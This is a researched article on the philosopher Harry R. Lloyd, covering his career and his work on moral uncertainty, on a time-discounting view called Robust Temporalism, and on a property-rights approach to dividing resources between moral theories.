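# Harry R. Lloyd: academic career and work on moral uncertainty, time discounting and AI alignment

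## Lloyd's academic career and the question of moral uncertainty

Harry R. Lloyd is a philosopher who works mostly in ethics, especially on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true rather than about ordinary facts. He took his first degree at Oxford, did doctoral study at Yale and has most recently published from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In 2021 he defended Robust Temporalism, the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save lives. In 2022 he proposed the Property Rights Theory, under which a person torn between moral theories divides her resources among them. His best-known work on artificial intelligence, from 2025, concerns how to choose values for an AI system when the people affected disagree about morality.

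### Career

Lloyd studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford before starting a PhD in philosophy at Yale, according to *Meet our 2022 Summer Research Fellows* (2022), a staff introduction from the Happier Lives Institute, which hired him for a summer. One of his first publications, a 2021 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, challenged the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that a harm matters more, morally, when it befalls a person than when an equally severe harm befalls a dog or a cow. Lloyd argued that our intuitions support this view rather less than they first seem to, according to a summary on the academic directory PhilPeople.

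In September 2021 Lloyd released *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), his defence of Robust Temporalism, as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). GPI was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 until the end of July 2025, where philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on questions relevant to doing the most good, impartially understood. Lloyd does not seem to have been on its staff. The paper gives a Yale e-mail address, the working paper series took contributions from outside scholars, and GPI's publication list, which marks staff and affiliates, identifies him as neither. His other known ties to the institute are its first graduate essay prize, which he also won in September 2021, and its Early Career Conference Programme, which he joined in the summer of 2022 to work on the ethics of time discounting, the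 practice of giving later benefits less weight than earlier ones.

That same summer Lloyd held a research fellowship at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing and how to improve it cheaply. The institute says it launched in June 2019 and describes its work as global priorities research, the same field as GPI's. Whether it still operates in late 2026 is unconfirmed. The institute intended the fellowship to give students and recent graduates research experience and personal mentoring (*Apply for our 2022 Summer Research Fellowship*, 2022). Almost 200 people applied and four got in. The terms were $500 a week for seven weeks of remote work, with a weekly supervisor call and a final report (Happier Lives Institute, *2022 Summer Research Fellowship*).

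Lloyd studied how to do "worldview diversification", one of the topics the institute had suggested to applicants. The phrase comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which promoted splitting a charitable budget among all plausible worldviews. People can reasonably disagree about what wellbeing is, how bad death is, or whether it is good to create extra happy people, and a donor who is unsure about these questions still has to decide where to give. The institute called the approach very popular but said it had not yet received sustained scrutiny. Lloyd's task was to find the best justification for it, judge how plausible that justification was, and work out exactly how one should diversify. The resulting report contained the Property Rights Theory.

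Lloyd's next fellowship, at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), was longer and much better paid. CAIS is a research and field-building nonprofit that the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks founded to make AI systems safer and more reliable. Its *About Us* page explains that it wants philosophers because the young field's concepts are still vague and philosophers clarify concepts. The fellowship ran from January to August 2023 and was open to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) lists a $60,000 grant, coverage of student fees and a housing stipend. Lloyd was still a doctoral student at Yale when he began the fellowship. His CAIS profile, *Harry Lloyd*, gives his interest as the intersection of machine ethics, AI safety and philosophical responses to moral uncertainty.

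The fellows wrote eighteen papers by CAIS's count, on subjects including corrigibility (whether an AI system will let people correct it or switch it off) and situations with several powerful AI systems at once. The guest speakers listed in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* included Kagan and Hilary Greaves, a former director of GPI and co-author of a bargaining theory of moral uncertainty that Lloyd has criticised and built on. Lloyd and two others from the programme, William D'Alessandro and Nathaniel Sharadin, published a short commentary in 2023 on large language models and biological risk. The fellowship seems to have run only once, since its page still lists applications for 2023 as closed and shows no later intake.

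By August 2025 Lloyd was affiliated with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), according to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), an article in the journal *Ergo*. His rank there is unclear. UNC's catalogue entry, *Department of Philosophy*, lists professors, assistant professors and teaching assistant professors, but not Lloyd. He may have held a postdoctoral or visiting post, or the list may come from a different year. The date of his doctorate, the title of his dissertation and his employer in late 2026 are also unconfirmed.

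Besides the *Ergo* article and the one on AI alignment, PhilPeople's page for the *University of North Carolina, Chapel Hill Department of Philosophy* lists two other papers by Lloyd for 2025. *Moral uncertainty and expected truthlikeness*, in *Synthese*, belongs with his main theme. *Gentrification: a philosophical analysis and critique*, in the *Journal of Urban Affairs*, starts from many urban geographers' doubts about how often gentrification forces residents out, and discusses how to evaluate the forms that do not. *Redistribution and selfishness*, also outside his main themes, appeared in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, and PhilPeople dates it to 2023.

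### Moral uncertainty and two rules for handling it

Suppose a woman in a restaurant is choosing between the chicken and the lentils. She knows how the farm treated the chicken, what each dish costs, and that she would enjoy the chicken slightly more. But she is morally uncertain, because she doesn't know whether a chicken's suffering matters morally. After thinking about it, she leans towards the view that it doesn't, though she can see the case for the other side, and reading more about poultry farming would not settle the question.

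In one sense of "should", her doubts make no difference. If animal suffering matters, she should order the lentils, whatever she believes. But she can't act on a truth she doesn't know, and the literature on moral uncertainty is about a second sense of the word, what she should do given her beliefs. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that there are norms of this second kind. They think that being unsure about morality does not change what one ought to do. Lloyd assumes that such norms exist and tries to work out what they are.

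A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. Kaczmarek and colleagues define it more exactly as the strength of a person's all-things-considered reasons for the option, according to that theory. These reasons include taste and convenience, so a theory that gives animals no weight can still favour the chicken a little.

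Suppose the diner has credence 0.7 in a theory on which animal suffering has no moral weight, and 0.3 in a theory on which it has a great deal. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Option | Animal suffering has no weight (credence 0.7) | Animal suffering weighs heavily (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 10 | −40 | (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −40) = −5 |
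| Lentils | 8 | 10 | (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 10) = 8.6 |

My Favourite Theory is the rule that one should follow the single moral theory in which one has the most credence. The diner has the most credence in the first theory, on which the chicken scores higher, 10 to 8, so she orders the chicken.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across moral theories, weighted by credence in each. The last column shows these averages, and the lentils' is much higher. The lentils are 2 points worse than the chicken if the first theory is true, but the chicken is 50 points worse if the second is true. Under this rule, she should therefore order the lentils once her credence in the second theory passes 1 in 26, or just under 4%. Under My Favourite Theory, she can ignore the second theory until it becomes more likely than the first.

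The obvious objection to My Favourite Theory is that indifference to stakes. A second objection is that its verdicts depend on how theories are counted. Suppose someone has credence 0.01 in each of 98 theories, all of which rank option A best and option B worst, and credence 0.02 in one other theory, which ranks B above A. That last theory is her favourite, so under the rule she should choose B, although she is 98% confident that A is better. The verdict depends on how finely she divides the views that favour A, which seems irrelevant to what she should choose.

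Maximising expected choiceworthiness is the more popular rule among philosophers who write on the subject, and it has a full chapter in the standard book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The main argument for it is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. In a well-known puzzle, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, floodwater is coming, and a rescuer cannot tell which shaft they are in. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither drowns ten for certain. Blocking one at random therefore saves 50 people on average, while blocking neither saves 90. Nearly everybody agrees that the rescuer should block neither, even though she knows that this is not the best option. Defenders of the rule argue that if averaging is right when the doubt is about where the miners are, it should also be right when the doubt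 is about morality.

But the miners' case has a common unit, lives, and the restaurant table does not. Its two middle columns come from different theories, and neither theory determines how many of its units equal one unit of the other. Dividing the second theory's figures by 100 preserves its ranking of the dishes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Yet the expected scores become 6.88 for the chicken and 5.63 for the lentils, which reverses the recommendation. If the −40 is instead multiplied by 100, a credence of about 1 in 2,000 in the second theory is enough to rule out the chicken. Philosophers call this last problem fanaticism: a theory that the diner thinks almost certainly false can determine her choices if its stakes are high enough. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the lack of a shared scale as perhaps the most important difference between moral and factual uncertainty.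 They think it weakens the analogy enough to make other rules worth looking for, though it does not refute the rule, and this seems a fair reading of where the argument stands.

Lloyd has a further objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness, which would hold even if the units problem were solved. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and you could stop it by putting your legs in its path and losing them. Most people think that this would be heroic, but that you may decline. Unless the two options tie, however, maximising expected choiceworthiness makes only one of them appropriate, so it either requires the sacrifice or rules it out, no matter how confident you are that morality leaves you the choice. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this hard to believe in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

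Kaczmarek and Lloyd trace the problem to the use of a single number for the strength of a person's reasons. They suggest that reasons can count towards an act being required and, separately, towards its being permissible. In their worked example, which borrows a theory of rights from the UNC philosopher Daniel Muñoz, saving the five has a requiring strength of 5 and a justifying strength of 5. Keeping your legs has a requiring strength of only ½, but a justifying strength of 10, because your body is yours. An act is permissible if its justifying strength at least equals the requiring strength of every alternative. Keeping your legs is therefore permissible, since 10 is more than 5, and so is sacrificing them to save the five, since 5 is more than ½. Kaczmarek and Lloyd then modify the expected-choiceworthiness rule to use these paired numbers, so that the more credence a person has in theories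 that leave her a choice, the more choice the rule can leave her.

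## Whether duties weaken with distance in time

Lloyd's defence of Robust Temporalism, which came before the work on moral uncertainty, starts from a thought experiment called Bunker. A woman will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker that houses two missile launchers. In five days, one missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people. In seventy years, a larger one will destroy another town, which will then have 6,000 people. She can deactivate only one of them, and all else is equal. Many of the people Lloyd discussed the case with thought she should stop the smaller missile.

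Almost no philosopher who writes about time discounting would agree with them, at least if the only reason is that one town's deaths come sooner. Lloyd therefore argues in the working paper only that Robust Temporalism is a live option that philosophers have dismissed too quickly, and does not claim to have proved it.

### What the view claims

Several philosophers have defended giving less weight to later people, usually because of something that tends to accompany lateness. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, considers discounting for kinship, since the present generation as a whole is more closely related to its children than to its remote descendants. Avner de-Shalit appeals to membership of a moral community that stretches across generations but weakens over time. Others point out that later people will probably be richer or live longer, so fairness favours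 helping those alive now. These arguments all use the date as a proxy, so the argument from wealth, for example, would give no reason to discount a distant generation that turned out to be poor. Robust Temporalism instead gives weight to time itself, measured from a person's choice to the harm or benefit it causes.

The view also implies that people are sometimes required, not just allowed, to favour those nearer in time, so the woman in the bunker would act wrongly if she saved the 6,000. But it does not imply that a later death is less bad, because it is about how strong a duty is. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism (the view that right acts are those with the best outcomes) think that a duty can require an act even when another act would have a better outcome.

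### Survey answers and failures of imagination

Critics often deny that ordinary people discount later lives, and they cite Frederick's *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), a survey of 401 people. The political philosopher Simon Caney cites its finding that 64% of respondents considered a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years equally bad. He also notes that 80% preferred a policy that saved 100 lives in each of three generations to one that saved 300 in the present generation and none afterwards.

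Lloyd replies that neither result conflicts with Robust Temporalism. The first question was about how bad the deaths are, not about which one we have the stronger duty to prevent. In the second, nearness conflicted with equality between generations, and someone can care about both while thinking that equality matters more in that case. Two other results from the same survey support discounting. The median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to match one that saved 100 this year, which implies a discount of about 1.2% a year. And 54% preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in twenty-five years to saving 55 now and 105 later, although the second programme saves ten more people.

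Lloyd concludes that the survey on balance supports discounting, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study. Even this conclusion seems slightly generous. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) had supported discounting more clearly, with a survey of 3,000 households in which people attached less importance to saving lives in the future. But Frederick found that the answers varied widely with the question, partly because some wordings made people think about uncertainty, and that many versions revealed no preference for current generations. Bunker may have the same problem, because somebody else might dismantle a missile or evacuate a town within seventy years, and people may not fully set that possibility aside when told to. The evidence about Bunker comes from Lloyd's conversations, not from a survey.

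Another challenge accepts that people have the intuition but attributes it to a failure of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou explained people's neglect of their own future wellbeing this way, and later psychology gives him some support. People picture future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones, and tend to see their future selves almost as other people. Lloyd doubts that this explanation applies to Bunker, where both towns are full of strangers. Many people still favour Town One even if we stipulate that technology and society will hardly change in seventy years, so that the two populations are equally easy to picture. Lloyd also cites two studies in which people who were more impatient about their own lives were not more impatient about public policy; in one of them, they were less so. This is a good answer to Pigou's explanation, but it doesn't address the worry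 about uncertainty.

### Regions of moral concern

Caney's main objection is that a person's date of birth is morally arbitrary. He sees no more reason for governments to favour people because of when they live than because of their race or gender. In the most original part of the paper, Lloyd replies by comparing nearness in time to friendship, parenthood or shared nationality, which many philosophers think create special obligations.

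The argument begins with what Lloyd calls an agent's region of moral concern, which contains all the places and times she could influence from here and now without violating the laws of nature. Physicists call this her future light cone. It excludes the past and any event too far away for light to reach in time. Nobody alive today can have a duty to prevent the Second World War, for example, so an agent needs to consider only this region when working out her duties.

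The woman in the bunker today and a resident of Town One in five days have nearly the same region, because almost everything that she might have a duty to influence, the resident might have a duty to influence as well. A resident of Town Two in seventy years can no longer influence the intervening decades. The first two people therefore share a moral burden that neither shares with the third. Lloyd suggests that sharing such a burden is a morally significant relationship, and that the duty to aid becomes stronger as two people's regions overlap more. On this view, the duty weakens with distance in time because the overlap shrinks.

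This also provides an answer to the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who asked why location in time should matter if location in space does not. Suppose that a rescuer can save either of two people, one near and one far away, who would otherwise die at the same moment. She can reach both, so their regions at that moment lie wholly inside hers. By symmetry, the overlaps are equally large, so the duty to save does not weaken with distance in space.

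The one exception involves duties not to harm people in ways that don't physically affect them. Some philosophers believe such harm is possible, for instance by destroying an artist's work after her death. For these duties, the relevant overlap is with the artist's region while she was working, which does vary with distance in space. But the effect is tiny. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the discount for someone there would be smaller than the discount for a next-door neighbour four seconds from now.

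The weak point is the idea of overlap, since Lloyd admits to having no general definition of its degree. If space and time are unbounded, the regions may be infinite, and it is unclear how one infinite overlap could be larger than another. Measuring overlap as a proportion does not help much. If the universe had a billion years left, a delay of seventy years would shrink a person's region by roughly three parts in ten million, whereas saving the 5,000 in Bunker requires a discount of more than a sixth. Lloyd could say that the duty is extremely sensitive to small differences in overlap, but the argument does not support that.

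It is also doubtful that this kind of sharing matters. SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek (2024) raise this doubt in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, the fullest published reply. Kaczmarek later worked with Lloyd on moral uncertainty. They ask why the overlap should be between burdens that people could have rather than those they do have. One reason to use possible burdens comes from a case about a divorced couple, George and Jane, who are now strangers but have the same duties to their children. If Jane and their daughter are trapped in a fire, George shares more actual burdens with Jane, yet he should obviously save the daughter. Lloyd told Beard and Kaczmarek that cases like this were part of the reason for choosing possible burdens.

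But counting possible burdens also has implausible results. People alive today could have been slave owners, and would then have owed their former slaves reparations, a duty that future generations could not share. Beard and Kaczmarek find it absurd that people should owe each other extra consideration merely because they could have been partners in crime. They accept that shared burdens can create special obligations when people are working together on a common project. That seems right, but working together is a much narrower relationship than the one Lloyd needs.

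The argument has another awkward consequence, this time for Lloyd in particular. A creature without moral agency has no duties, and so no region of moral concern. Moral agents would therefore have stronger duties to one another, other things equal, than to such a creature. Lloyd accepts that this fits naturally with a hierarchy of moral status. But in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* (2021), the article against Shelly Kagan, Lloyd argues that such hierarchies face a dilemma. If status depends on people's actual capacities, human beings with severe cognitive impairments rank far below other humans, which is unacceptable. If it depends on something more remote, such as the typical capacities of their species, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. Lloyd instead endorses the view that all or almost all animals have the same status. The working paper cites the article in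 a footnote but does not reconcile the two. In the article Lloyd also writes as a "card-carrying consequentialist". Consequentialists do not usually defend special obligations, which is some reason to think the working paper explores a position that Lloyd may not hold.

### A discount factor with a floor

A discount factor is the number by which a duty's strength is multiplied to reflect its distance in time. If we assume for simplicity that a duty's strength before discounting is proportional to the number of lives saved, the duty to save n people t years from now has strength Δ(t) × n, where Δ(t) is the discount factor at t years.

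In Bunker, a low discount rate is enough to favour saving the 5,000. At half a per cent a year, 6,000 lives in seventy years count for about as much as 4,200 today. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, use another example to discredit time preference. They ask whether to save one person from torture in ten years or two people in 100 years, and think it clear that we should save the two. Discounting at half a per cent a year gives the same answer.

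The difficulty arises over longer periods, because a factor that falls by a fixed percentage every year approaches zero. At 3% a year, Δ(t) = 0.97^t, which drops below one billionth after about 681 years. Saving one person now would then outweigh saving a billion people that far in the future. At 0.5% a year, the same happens after about 4,130 years. Lloyd thinks no distance in time could justify such a ranking.

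The solution is a factor that never falls below some positive floor. Lloyd's account of special obligations gives a reason to expect one. Friends have a stronger claim on us than strangers, but we also have a general duty to strangers. Similarly, our extra duty to people near in time comes on top of a general duty to everyone, which remains however weak the extra duty becomes. A simple factor of this shape is Δ(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.97^t, which starts at 1 and approaches 0.5. The numbers are only illustrative, but the table shows how the floor affects Bunker.

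| Discount factor | Timing of the two attacks | Duty to save the 5,000 | Duty to save the 6,000 | Stronger duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97^t | 5 days and 70 years | 4,998 | 712 | The 5,000 |
| 0.97^t | Both 200 years later | 11.3 | 1.6 | The 5,000 |
| 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.97^t | 5 days and 70 years | 4,999 | 3,356 | The 5,000 |
| 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.97^t | Both 200 years later | 2,506 | 3,001 | The 6,000 |

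With the constant rate, postponing both attacks by the same amount weakens both duties in the same proportion, so the stronger duty stays the stronger one. Economists call this time consistency, and only a constant rate guarantees it. With the floor, which duty is stronger changes once the delay passes about 48 years. Far enough in advance, both duties are discounted almost to the floor, so the duty to the larger town is stronger. As the first attack approaches, the duty to the 5,000 grows faster and becomes the stronger one. A morally perfect agent could therefore have a reason to limit her own options now, so that she cannot later do what will by then be her stronger duty.

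Lloyd concedes that this sounds odd, and offers a case in which it seems acceptable. A morally perfect man is setting up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist, so he wants it to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia that displays her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. Once he has remarried, his strongest obligation will be to support his second wife's research. His strongest obligation now is to his first wife, which gives him a reason to write a charter that permanently commits the money to the museum. He may also have reasons not to, such as staying free to meet his later obligations, and a compromise might be best.

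The example shows that a perfectly moral person's duties can conflict over time in this way, but it is less like Bunker than it first looks. The husband's obligations change because one wife dies and he marries another, while in Bunker only the date changes. To accept the parallel, one must already think that nearness in time is a relationship in the sense that marriage is. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, also argues for consistency itself. He agrees that consistency has little intuitive appeal on its own, but derives it from two other normative premises. If that derivation carries over from utility to duties, a defender of the floor has to reject one of those premises.

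### Drugs, climate and human extinction

A public health service with a fixed budget can often save more lives by waiting ten years for a drug's patent to expire than by buying the drug now. The philosopher James Wilson argues that time preference cannot justify buying now, because this would require a discount rate of at least 3% a year, at which a benefit in 100 years would count for less than 5% of the same benefit today. Lloyd answers that the rate need not stay constant. His answer works because the weight given to a benefit could fall to 0.74 after ten years, as Wilson's figure requires, and still level off at 0.5.

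Wilson also finds such a steep discount implausible for climate change. Lloyd points out that emitters are inflicting harm, not just failing to help, and that the duty not to harm may weaken at a different rate from the duty to help. Friendship seems to strengthen both duties, and most of the Robust Temporalists Lloyd has talked to think that nearness in time does too. If they are right, Robust Temporalism makes it easier to defend raising emissions to relieve hunger today. Some of them would discount the duty not to kill even more steeply than the duty to save, but Lloyd takes no position on the rates.

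The question matters most for strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future usually matter most because so many people may live then. Lloyd tests this view with a donor who could save about one life by giving $3,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Estimates of the cost of reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology range from $0.10 to $100 per year of life. Lloyd uses the lowest, which most favours longtermism. A seventy-year life then costs $7, so the same donation adds 500 lives in expectation, nearly all in the very distant future. Lloyd also grants that the duty to bring people into existence is as strong as the duty to save them. The donor should still give to the Against Malaria Foundation if the floor of the discount factor is somewhat below 1/500, or 0.002, and Lloyd finds such a floor reasonably plausible.

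The floor of 0.5 in the table is 250 times too high to block the longtermist argument, and on other estimates it would have to be lower still. Greaves and colleagues suggest that £10,000 spent on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe could do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four lives for the best short-term charities. On those figures, the floor must be below 1/2,500. They assume an expected future population of 100 trillion and add that even a tiny chance of settling other solar systems would make it far larger. If it were a million times larger, the floor would have to be below one billionth, which Lloyd rules out because he refuses ever to put one person before a billion. Robust Temporalism can therefore block the longtermist argument on some estimates but not on others.

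In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener doubts that special relationships of any kind, including Lloyd's, can stop duties to people in the far future from dominating. Riedener argues that we owe a good deal even to contemporaries with whom we have no special relationship, and that if we owe as much to people in the far future, their numbers will still make those duties dominate. Lloyd can reply that, on the regions argument, every moral agent alive today has a special relationship with every other, so what we owe a stranger now could be almost entirely special obligation.

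But the floor is below 1/500 only if the special part of the duty to a contemporary is more than 499 times as strong as the general part. We owe only the general part to present creatures without moral agency. If that part is equally strong for everyone, then, other things equal, we should save one moral agent today before 500 contemporaries who lack moral agency, possibly including infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. This is an extreme form of the first horn of Lloyd's own dilemma about moral status. This implication seems a stronger reason to doubt the conclusion about malaria than anything in the longtermists' estimates.

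Lloyd's paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and in February 2025 PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, still listed it as a 2021 working paper. Beard and Kaczmarek, its main respondents, also defend a time preference, but on different grounds. They argue that only people alive now can help people alive now, while later people can get help both from us and from their contemporaries. If everyone cared equally about everyone they could help, later people would receive more care in total, so we should concentrate somewhat on the present. They leave open what follows if we are confident that later people will not help one another. Their argument also does not seem to cover Bunker, where by stipulation nobody else will stop the second missile.

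Beard and Kaczmarek also draw the opposite conclusion about extinction. In their view, a time preference greatly weakens the case for making a good future slightly better but barely weakens the case for ensuring that there is a future at all. How much it weakens the second case depends on the discount rate, which they do not specify. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, takes a middle position, arguing that distant future people already have rights against us because they will probably exist, but that these rights are less stringent than those of people who exist now. On this view, protecting the far future should be a key priority but not an overriding one.

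## Dividing resources between moral theories

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd's 2022 report from the Happier Lives Institute fellowship, begins with a case he calls Distribution. A banker plans to give away most of her lifetime earnings. She has credence 0.6 in a moral theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 0.4 in a theory on which charities that benefit future generations are. She knows exactly what each donation would achieve, so she is uncertain only about morality.

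Proportionality means splitting resources between the causes that rival theories favour, in proportion to one's credence in each theory. Here the banker would give 60% to global health and 40% to future generations, which is what many people would suggest. Neither of the two standard rules produces this split. Under My Favourite Theory, the banker gives everything to global health, because the theory that favours it is more likely.

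Maximising expected choiceworthiness usually gives the same answer. Suppose the two theories share a scale, and on each theory a dollar to its favoured charity is worth five dollars to the other. If h% of the money goes to global health, the outcome scores 5h + (100 − h) on the first theory and h + 5(100 − h) on the second. The average, weighted by credence, is 260 + 0.8h, which rises steadily with h and is highest when all the money goes to global health. The rule can recommend a split if each extra dollar to a charity does less good than the last, but the split will match the banker's credences only by coincidence.

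The standard rules may be right and the intuition a bias. Investors who are offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, and those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd raises this worry and answers that the intuition about Distribution survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about factual uncertainty. This answer rests on one philosopher's intuitions, so much depends on whether a good theory can be built around them.

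### Shares, trades and contracts

The Property Rights Theory is modelled on a market. Lloyd imagines a representative for each moral theory, who is certain that the theory is true and wants whatever it favours. Each representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and may spend it or trade it. The person should do whatever the representatives would together do with their shares. In Distribution, the representatives have nothing to offer each other, so each spends its share and the money is split 60/40.

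Moral theories can differ on which resources matter most, which makes trade between their representatives possible. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who is choosing a career and where to donate. On one theory, the world most needs her to do climate research. On the other, it most needs her money for global health. Each theory's representative owns a share of her working hours and savings, so the health representative can sell hours to the climate representative for cash. Kathleen might then spend more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would suggest, while giving all her spare money to global health. If research were possible only as a full-time career, the climate representative might be unable to afford all the hours. Kathleen might then work full time as a software developer and divide her donations in proportion to her credences.

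There is usually a range of prices that both sides would accept. To choose one, Lloyd tentatively uses a rule called Position Maximin. The rule considers only deals that leave no representative worse off than having no deal, and that can't be changed to benefit one representative without hurting another. Each representative scores a deal by the fraction of these deals that it doesn't prefer to that one. The rule selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. In simple haggling over a price, this is the middle of the range. Because the rule uses only rankings, it works even for theories that don't specify how much better one option is than another.

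Representatives can also make contracts about how to spend what they own. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. If each representative spends its half of her savings separately, one pays for a fertility programme, the other pays for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, though less than the programme each theory favours. The representatives would therefore agree to spend everything on nets.

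Contracts can also cover later choices. In another of Lloyd's examples, someone with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of money now and will get another 100 later. The purchase that matters most on the first theory is available only now, and the one that matters most on the second is available only later. If each theory's representative spends half the money both times, the result scores 750 on each theory. If the first theory's representative controls all the money now and the second's controls all of it later, the result scores 1,100 on each.

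But Lloyd does not let an old contract bind someone who has changed her mind. If she loses most of her credence in a theory, its representative loses most of its claims, even those for which it has already given something in return. Otherwise the "dead hand" of her past credences would govern her. At each choice she must work out what the representatives would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

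The same applies to news about facts, with a strange result. In one case, a representative gives up its say over today's money in return for protection in case a second sum arrives, which has a 20% chance of happening. Under the original deal, about 75 of the second 100 units go to the purchase it wants. Once the money arrives, Lloyd recalculates as if this had always been certain, and the figure falls to about 55. The representative therefore gets less protection than it bargained for because the event it wanted protection against has happened.

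Many moral choices are indivisible. Lloyd handles these by giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in its theory. The winner decides what the person does, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flood that threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. The rescuer can save all the giraffes, all the canaries, or six giraffes and twelve canaries. She divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which (for the sake of the example) a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. A lottery between the two extremes has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's, while the compromise is worth 18 and 9. (The paper gives 16 and 8, which does not fit the number of animals saved,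 but the result is the same.) Both representatives would therefore agree to the compromise without a draw.

### Advantages and costs

Lloyd argues that the theory, as well as supporting Proportionality, gives each moral view the most influence over the choices that matter most on that view. It can also measure the value of moral knowledge. Suppose a compromise scores 900 on each of two theories, and each would score 1,000 if it had full control. Each representative would give up as much as 100 points for an infallible oracle, since each is certain that the oracle will confirm its own theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the oracle the same value.

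One drawback of the theory is its complexity. A full calculation has to cover all the choices a person has faced and the contracts her representatives might make about future ones. Lloyd replies that rival theories are also complicated, and that people could use a simpler rule of thumb, though the report does not supply one. This is a reasonable defence of the theory's truth, but it gives the donor little guidance outside simple cases like Distribution.

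A second objection comes from the analogy with factual uncertainty, which nobody thinks we should handle by giving each hypothesis a budget. Lloyd denies the analogy, partly because moral theories lack a shared scale. Another difference is that over many rolls of a die, the policy with the best average will almost certainly do best in total, whereas moral mistakes don't average out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every choice of the same kind. This is true, but it doesn't give Lloyd all the support he needs, because averaging still seems right in the miners' case, where the rescuer faces her choice only once.

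Lloyd's third difference is that moral theories disagree about how to treat risk. If moral uncertainty should work like factual uncertainty, a person who is unsure how to treat risk must also be unsure how to treat her moral uncertainty. She would then need a way to handle that further doubt, and so on without end.

The most serious drawback Lloyd discusses is that the Property Rights Theory ignores differences in stakes between theories. If someone moves her credence from one theory to another that ranks everything identically, but on which everything matters a hundred times more, nothing changes. Lloyd accepts this because, on the view defended in the report, it makes no sense to compare amounts of choiceworthiness between theories. His main example contrasts total utilitarianism, which values the sum of happiness, with average utilitarianism, which values the average. If a unit of each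 counts equally, then raising the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times more on the total view. Any other exchange rate gives equally implausible results in some other case. The example is strong, but it covers only these two theories, and other pairs may be comparable.

### The Nash bargaining solution and the 2025 theory

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had already studied bargaining between moral theories, using a formula that extends the work of the mathematician John Nash. The disagreement point is what each party to a bargain gets if no agreement is reached. The asymmetric Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, each gain raised to the power of that party's weight. With two theories whose credences are c₁ and c₂, it is the option a that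 maximises

(v₁(a) − d₁)^c₁ × (v₂(a) − d₂)^c₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the values that the theories give to the option, and d₁ and d₂ are the values they give to the disagreement point.

In a simple version of Distribution, each theory values only its own charity, in proportion to the money it receives, and gets nothing without an agreement. If a fraction x goes to global health, the quantity to maximise is x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4. Its logarithm, 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), peaks at the same point and is easier to maximise. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), so x = 0.6. This is the maximum because the product is zero if either charity gets everything. The same steps give x = c for any credence c. The logarithm is also the expected choiceworthiness for two theories on a shared scale that value money logarithmically, so this is one of the coincidences in which maximising expected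 choiceworthiness supports Proportionality.

Lloyd objects that the result depends on each theory's attitude to risk. Suppose that the health theory is risk-averse and values a fraction x of the money at √x, while the other theory is unchanged. If the disagreement point is a lottery in which each theory's chance of controlling all the money equals its credence, global health gets only about half. Lloyd says that it also gets half if the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, but the formula then gives 3/7, or about 43%. This lower figure slightly strengthens the objection, because there seems to be no reason why a theory should lose money for being risk-averse.

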